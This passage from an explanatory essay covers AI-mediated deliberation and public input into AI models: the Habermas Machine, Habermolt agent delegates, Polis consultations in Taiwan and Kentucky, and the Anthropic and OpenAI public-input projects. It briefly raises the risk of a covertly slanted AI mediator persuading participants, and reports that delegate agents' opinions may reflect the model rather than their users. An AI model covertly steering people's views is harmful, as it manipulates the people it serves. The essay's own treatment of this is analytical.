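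The paper concludes that the danger is smaller than survey experiments suggest, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. A mediator doesn't have to, because participants have come to discuss the policy and must read the mediator's statements closely enough to rank them. The small effect of the covert chatbot is therefore weak evidence about a slanted mediator, whose influence could be closer to that of the open conversation. Participants can vote a statement down or criticise it, which should limit crude attempts to sway them, but nobody seems to have tested subtle ones.

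People may also be less critical of a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against them. Those who believed they were talking to a person argued back more and were persuaded less. Many of the others saw no point in trying to change an AI's mind. Sætra similarly worries that people who think of an AI mediator as neutral will examine its statements less carefully. The Habermas Machine's users knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, but unlike Tomaino's participants, they could change the text through their critiques, which gave them a reason to object.

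### Bigger groups, tactics and real stakes

The published experiments used groups of about five people. A current language model can read a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking everyone's approval in a large group might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check a statement against a thousand opinions, or to notice if the model had invented some of them.

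One proposal is for the Habermas Machine to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then combine the tables' statements in ten groups of ten, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is a considerable advantage over a single summary.

The risk of this proposal, which is still untested, is that merging the statements could remove a minority's view. Suppose 100 of the residents share an unpopular view and sit one to a table. Each might get a clause in their table's statement, but that clause could be cut in either of the next two rounds of merging. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, they would write ten whole statements. The seating plan could therefore affect the result as much as the voting rule does.

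The experiments also don't show what happens when people try to manipulate the process. The method relies on participants writing what they think. The machine uses their written opinions to predict how they would rank the drafts, so someone could exaggerate their opinion to pull the drafts their way. Tessler and colleagues expect that some people would learn to do this with repeated use. Participants paid by the hour to discuss the retirement age had little reason to try, but a trade union or an employers' federation would have more reason if the statement were going to influence the law.

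Some people might refuse to take part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, so experience might change some of their minds. But an assembly that sceptics avoid is not representative, and the DeepMind experiments can't measure this problem because all their participants had agreed to take part.

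### AI mediators and delegates since then

No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments. The closest recent test of an AI mediator, in Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), involved a private dispute. In it, 164 people played the seller of a basketball jersey, with a refund, two bad reviews and possible apologies at stake. A language model played the buyer, and each seller had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

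The talks collapsed in 47.3% of cases with the AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with no mediator. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Sellers' messages expressed less negative emotion after the AI intervened, while the human mediators had no significant effect. But another language model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched human ones only moderately. The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. Together with DeepMind's result, this suggests that AI can outperform novices at some of a mediator's work, though neither study compared it with professionals.

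A second project removes people from most of the process. On Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*, each user has an AI agent that interviews them, remembers their views and joins discussions on their behalf. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Michiel Bakker, one of the website's creators, also co-led the work on the Habermas Machine. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

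The agents tended to write similar opinions. On a similarity measure where 1 means practically the same text, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that some of the views came from the model rather than the user.

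The winning statements were also vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten of the discussions, using two language models as judges. The site's own method scored highest for representing the agents, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for giving a policymaker something to act on. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about how well that model's statements represented the agents, so it isn't clear how much representation is lost when a statement is more specific.

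Users can correct what their agent has written, which is meant to keep the system accurate. Of the 91 people who had an agent hosted by the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or may never have checked it.

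## Public input into government decisions and AI models

Outside such experiments, governments and AI companies have used related tools, mostly Polis, on questions they had to decide, and participants' power has varied a lot. Participants are heard if someone records their views and passes them on. They have influence if they change the decision, and authority if the decision-maker must follow their choice. For example, a town that asks residents about a bus route and files the answers has heard them. If it moves two stops as a result, the residents have had influence. To have authority, they would need something like a binding referendum.

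Organisers usually report how many people took part and how much they agreed, which shows only that people were heard. To judge whether participants had influence, readers also need to know who chose the question, who took part and who had to act on the result.

### Taiwan and Uber

The best-known case of Polis influencing a government decision comes from Taiwan. In 2015 the government had to decide how to regulate Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. It put the question to vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers had helped set up. Anyone could join the Polis conversation, so the participants selected themselves. At first their votes split them into supporters and opponents of Uber. Over the following weeks people wrote statements that both groups could accept, for example that all drivers should have proper insurance. Officials then discussed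 these points with Uber and the taxi associations at a meeting broadcast online.

In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that could take bookings through an app and didn't have to be yellow. Uber suspended its service for two months in early 2017, after the government raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and returned in partnership with car rental companies. The participants seem to have influenced the rules, but officials wrote them and would probably have regulated Uber in some way without Polis.

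### Bowling Green and We the People

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and is expected to have 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025 Jigsaw and a local consultancy, InnoEngine, ran a month-long Polis conversation called "What Could BG Be?". Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that nearly 8,000 residents took part, contributing 3,940 ideas and casting more than a million votes. The participants were again self-selected, made up about 5% of the county's population and cast an average of about 125 votes each. Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which uses a language model to sort and summarise comments, turned the results into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

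The county's strategic plan, BG 2050 (2026), followed in April 2026. Eight groups of volunteers reviewed the public feedback and combined it with their own ideas, and InnoEngine condensed their recommendations into nine priorities, including riverfront development, childcare and a wider range of housing. One of the eight groups dealt with "storytelling", and the first of the nine priorities is to tell a consistent story about the region. Because the groups mixed the residents' ideas with their own, a proposal's presence in the plan doesn't prove that the votes put it there. The residents were heard and may well have had influence, but they had no authority, since the plan only makes recommendations to the county.

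Jigsaw then joined the Napolitan Institute, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen founded in 2024, on a national project called We the People. The institute recruited more than 2,400 Americans, five from every congressional district, to discuss freedom and equality (Napolitan Institute, 2025). Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that participants wrote in their own words, responded to one another's ideas and voted on propositions that AI had drafted from the conversation. Afterwards, 94% said they felt represented. Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* reports that the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40% to 68%.

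In 2026 the institute published a declaration of 27 shared ideals, most of which had more than 80% support, as Ground News' *AI polling* reports. One was that the law should apply to everyone in the same way. People on both sides of an argument about affirmative action could accept that, so it doesn't show that Americans are close to agreeing on policy. Nobody had to act on the declaration. The project's main result is that people felt heard, which has some value because many Americans don't.

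### Why the public should have a say in AI

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide whether it should give opinions on abortion, write erotica or argue for a political party. The argument for public input starts from the claim that reasonable people disagree about the values involved in such decisions. Making the model more capable doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." The premise is hard to deny, but it covers only part of what a model does, since no public consultation is needed on whether a model should do arithmetic correctly.

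The argument also assumes that people should have a say in rules that affect them, which is close to Habermas's test for a valid norm. One objection is that users who dislike a model can switch to another, but job applicants can't choose which model an employer uses to read their letters. A second objection is that aircraft design affects passengers, who happily leave it to engineers. That comparison suits technical questions better than questions of value, where engineers have no special expertise.

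Finally, the companies have no mandate to make these choices for everyone. Diez (2026), in *Frontier Politics*, argues that the leading AI companies act almost like states but without democratic oversight. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that without an alternative, "private defaults become global rules". The lack of a mandate matters more here than when newspapers choose their editorial line, which few people mind, because there are many newspapers but only a handful of companies make the leading models.

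Someone could accept all of this and conclude that parliaments, which do have a mandate, should regulate AI. Supporters of public input can answer that no law will specify how a chatbot should respond to every kind of question, so someone at the company will have to decide the rest. This is a good argument for giving outsiders a say, but it doesn't settle whether they should advise the company or overrule it.

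### Alignment assemblies and Collective Constitutional AI

The Collective Intelligence Project launched its alignment assemblies in 2023. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes an early pilot in which OpenAI was a partner. Since 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project has also run Global Dialogues, regular rounds of questions about AI for roughly a thousand people in dozens of countries. Developers can use the answers to learn what people in different countries want, but participants have no power over a model.

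The project with Anthropic went further by using the answers to train a model. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of written principles called a constitution. For each of many prompts, a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and training pushes the new model towards the kind of response picked. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the experiment, Anthropic acknowledged that this gives developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values.

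*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part, in a sample that mirrored the population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers told participants in the instructions that the process would produce rules for an AI chatbot. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

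### From votes to principles

The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or impossible to put into practice through training, which left only 275. Most of these decisions were probably easy, but some involved judgement. For example, the moderators removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model has no way to do so, but a participant might have wanted the company to give the model that ability.

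Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they included was 0.723, which with two groups means an estimated agreement of at least 72% in each. They then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

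Participants agreed on most statements. The exceptions included two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to be included in the constitution. The selection rule is designed to leave out such statements, but as a result the public constitution gives the least guidance on the questions where people most need a decision.

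About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity and presenting all sides, and it includes guidance to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. It also tends to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often describes what to avoid.

### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two small models the same way except for the constitution. The Public model used the public's principles, and the Standard model used Anthropic's.

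| | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The new principles did not reduce the model's abilities. The Elo scores, which use a rating system from chess, come from people who chat with two models at once and choose the better reply. A gap of 22 points means the Standard model would win about 53% of the time. The paper calls this difference only just significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The paper's table also labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, so it is safest not to draw conclusions from it.

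The clearest effect was on social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. The emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability, though the experiment didn't test principles individually.

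The Public model was trained on the public's wishes, but its answers to a set of opinion poll questions resembled those of Americans slightly less than the Standard model's did. The difference was 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. This is probably because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often, as participants had asked for impartiality rather than a model that shared their views.

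The experiment shows that public input can change a model, but none of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues say so, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow a given principle. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, so some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. Anthropic calls this choice "likely a mistake".

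### OpenAI's projects

OpenAI began with its 2023 programme "Democratic Inputs to AI", which gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The teams produced prototypes, but OpenAI did not commit to adopting what participants decided.

The later work dealt with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choice. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

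The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly for that reason. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified the rules on political content aimed at a broad audience but did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single responses and had no reason to think about mass political persuasion. That explanation is sensible, and an assembly with time to study the subject could have considered mass persuasion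 too.

### What reached the models people use

Anthropic used one principle from the public constitution in a released model, Claude 3. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the March 2024 release, states that the company added a principle on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic had already published most of the other principles in May 2023. So the participants influenced Claude 3, but Anthropic decided which of their ideas to use.

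The effect of OpenAI's survey on its models is harder to trace. The survey changed the Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company says its released models don't yet fully match it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given the public authority over how its models behave. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve it. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. Anthropic calls its 2026 constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, but that authority is over Claude and its training, and Anthropic itself writes the constitution.

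### Objections to asking the public

The thousand Americans in the Anthropic project can't speak for everyone who uses Claude, and they weren't typical of Americans either. To take part, they had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news articles about it. Huang and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but hearing of ChatGPT takes less interest than discussing generative AI and reading about it. The sample also wasn't matched by race, because the survey company didn't track it. OpenAI's participants came from more countries, but all of them had to read English.

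Defenders can reply that a company's employees are even less representative. The screening also had a practical purpose, because pilot participants who knew little about AI submitted off-topic statements. Teaching participants about the subject first, as citizens' assemblies do, costs more than an online survey but doesn't exclude the people who know least about a technology that may affect them.

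Agreement may also depend on vagueness. Under the public constitution, a model should give balanced information that reflects all sides, but it should also not expand on conspiracy theories. A model can't fully do both when a user asks whether the moon landing was faked. The Public model explained why the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The Public model's response was a sensible way to resolve the conflict, but the participants hadn't chosen it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. *C3AI* summarises earlier research which found that a few general principles can make a model fairly harmless, but that specific ones are better for steering the details of its behaviour.

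Asking about particular responses, as OpenAI did, avoids some of the vagueness. But someone then has to work out general rules from thousands of rankings, and OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the rules it inferred. A process could cover both cases and rules by letting people judge cases, drafting a rule from their judgements and putting the draft to a vote.

Popular principles can also be wrong. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the Anthropic process as a kind of majority rule. This understates the protection for the smaller opinion group, which could have blocked any principle that more than 28% of its members did not support. But minorities without a group of their own had no such power, and both groups can share a prejudice.

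Huang and colleagues answer with an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that people will not agree on the true moral theory, so developers should look for principles that are widely held to be fair, through a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. This is a good reason to prefer public input to one company's moral opinions, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the public is badly mistaken about, say, the treatment of animals. Companies also protect some rules from public opinion. OpenAI says it is less likely to change higher-ranking rules in the Spec in response to public input.

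### Citizenwashing

Some political scientists accuse companies and public institutions of "citizenwashing", which means using a participatory process to make their decisions look democratic. The AI projects give them some grounds for this, because the companies decided what to ask and which answers to use, and participants had no recourse if the companies ignored them. Even Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, has said that the incentives of such companies are completely misaligned with the common good.

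Some evidence counts against the charge that the project was a publicity exercise. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published their data, examples of the statements they rejected and a long list of their own mistakes. Huang and colleagues also warn that their own work could distract from public input into how AI companies are run. A company also has reasons to keep the final say, since it has to deal with risks that participants never considered.

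Anthropic wrote that members of the public had "collectively directed the behavior of a language model". That is roughly true of the research model, but the same people contributed only one principle to Claude 3. A company that wanted to answer its critics could promise in advance either to adopt any principle that passed a set threshold or to publish its reasons for refusing. No leading AI company appears to have made such a promise.
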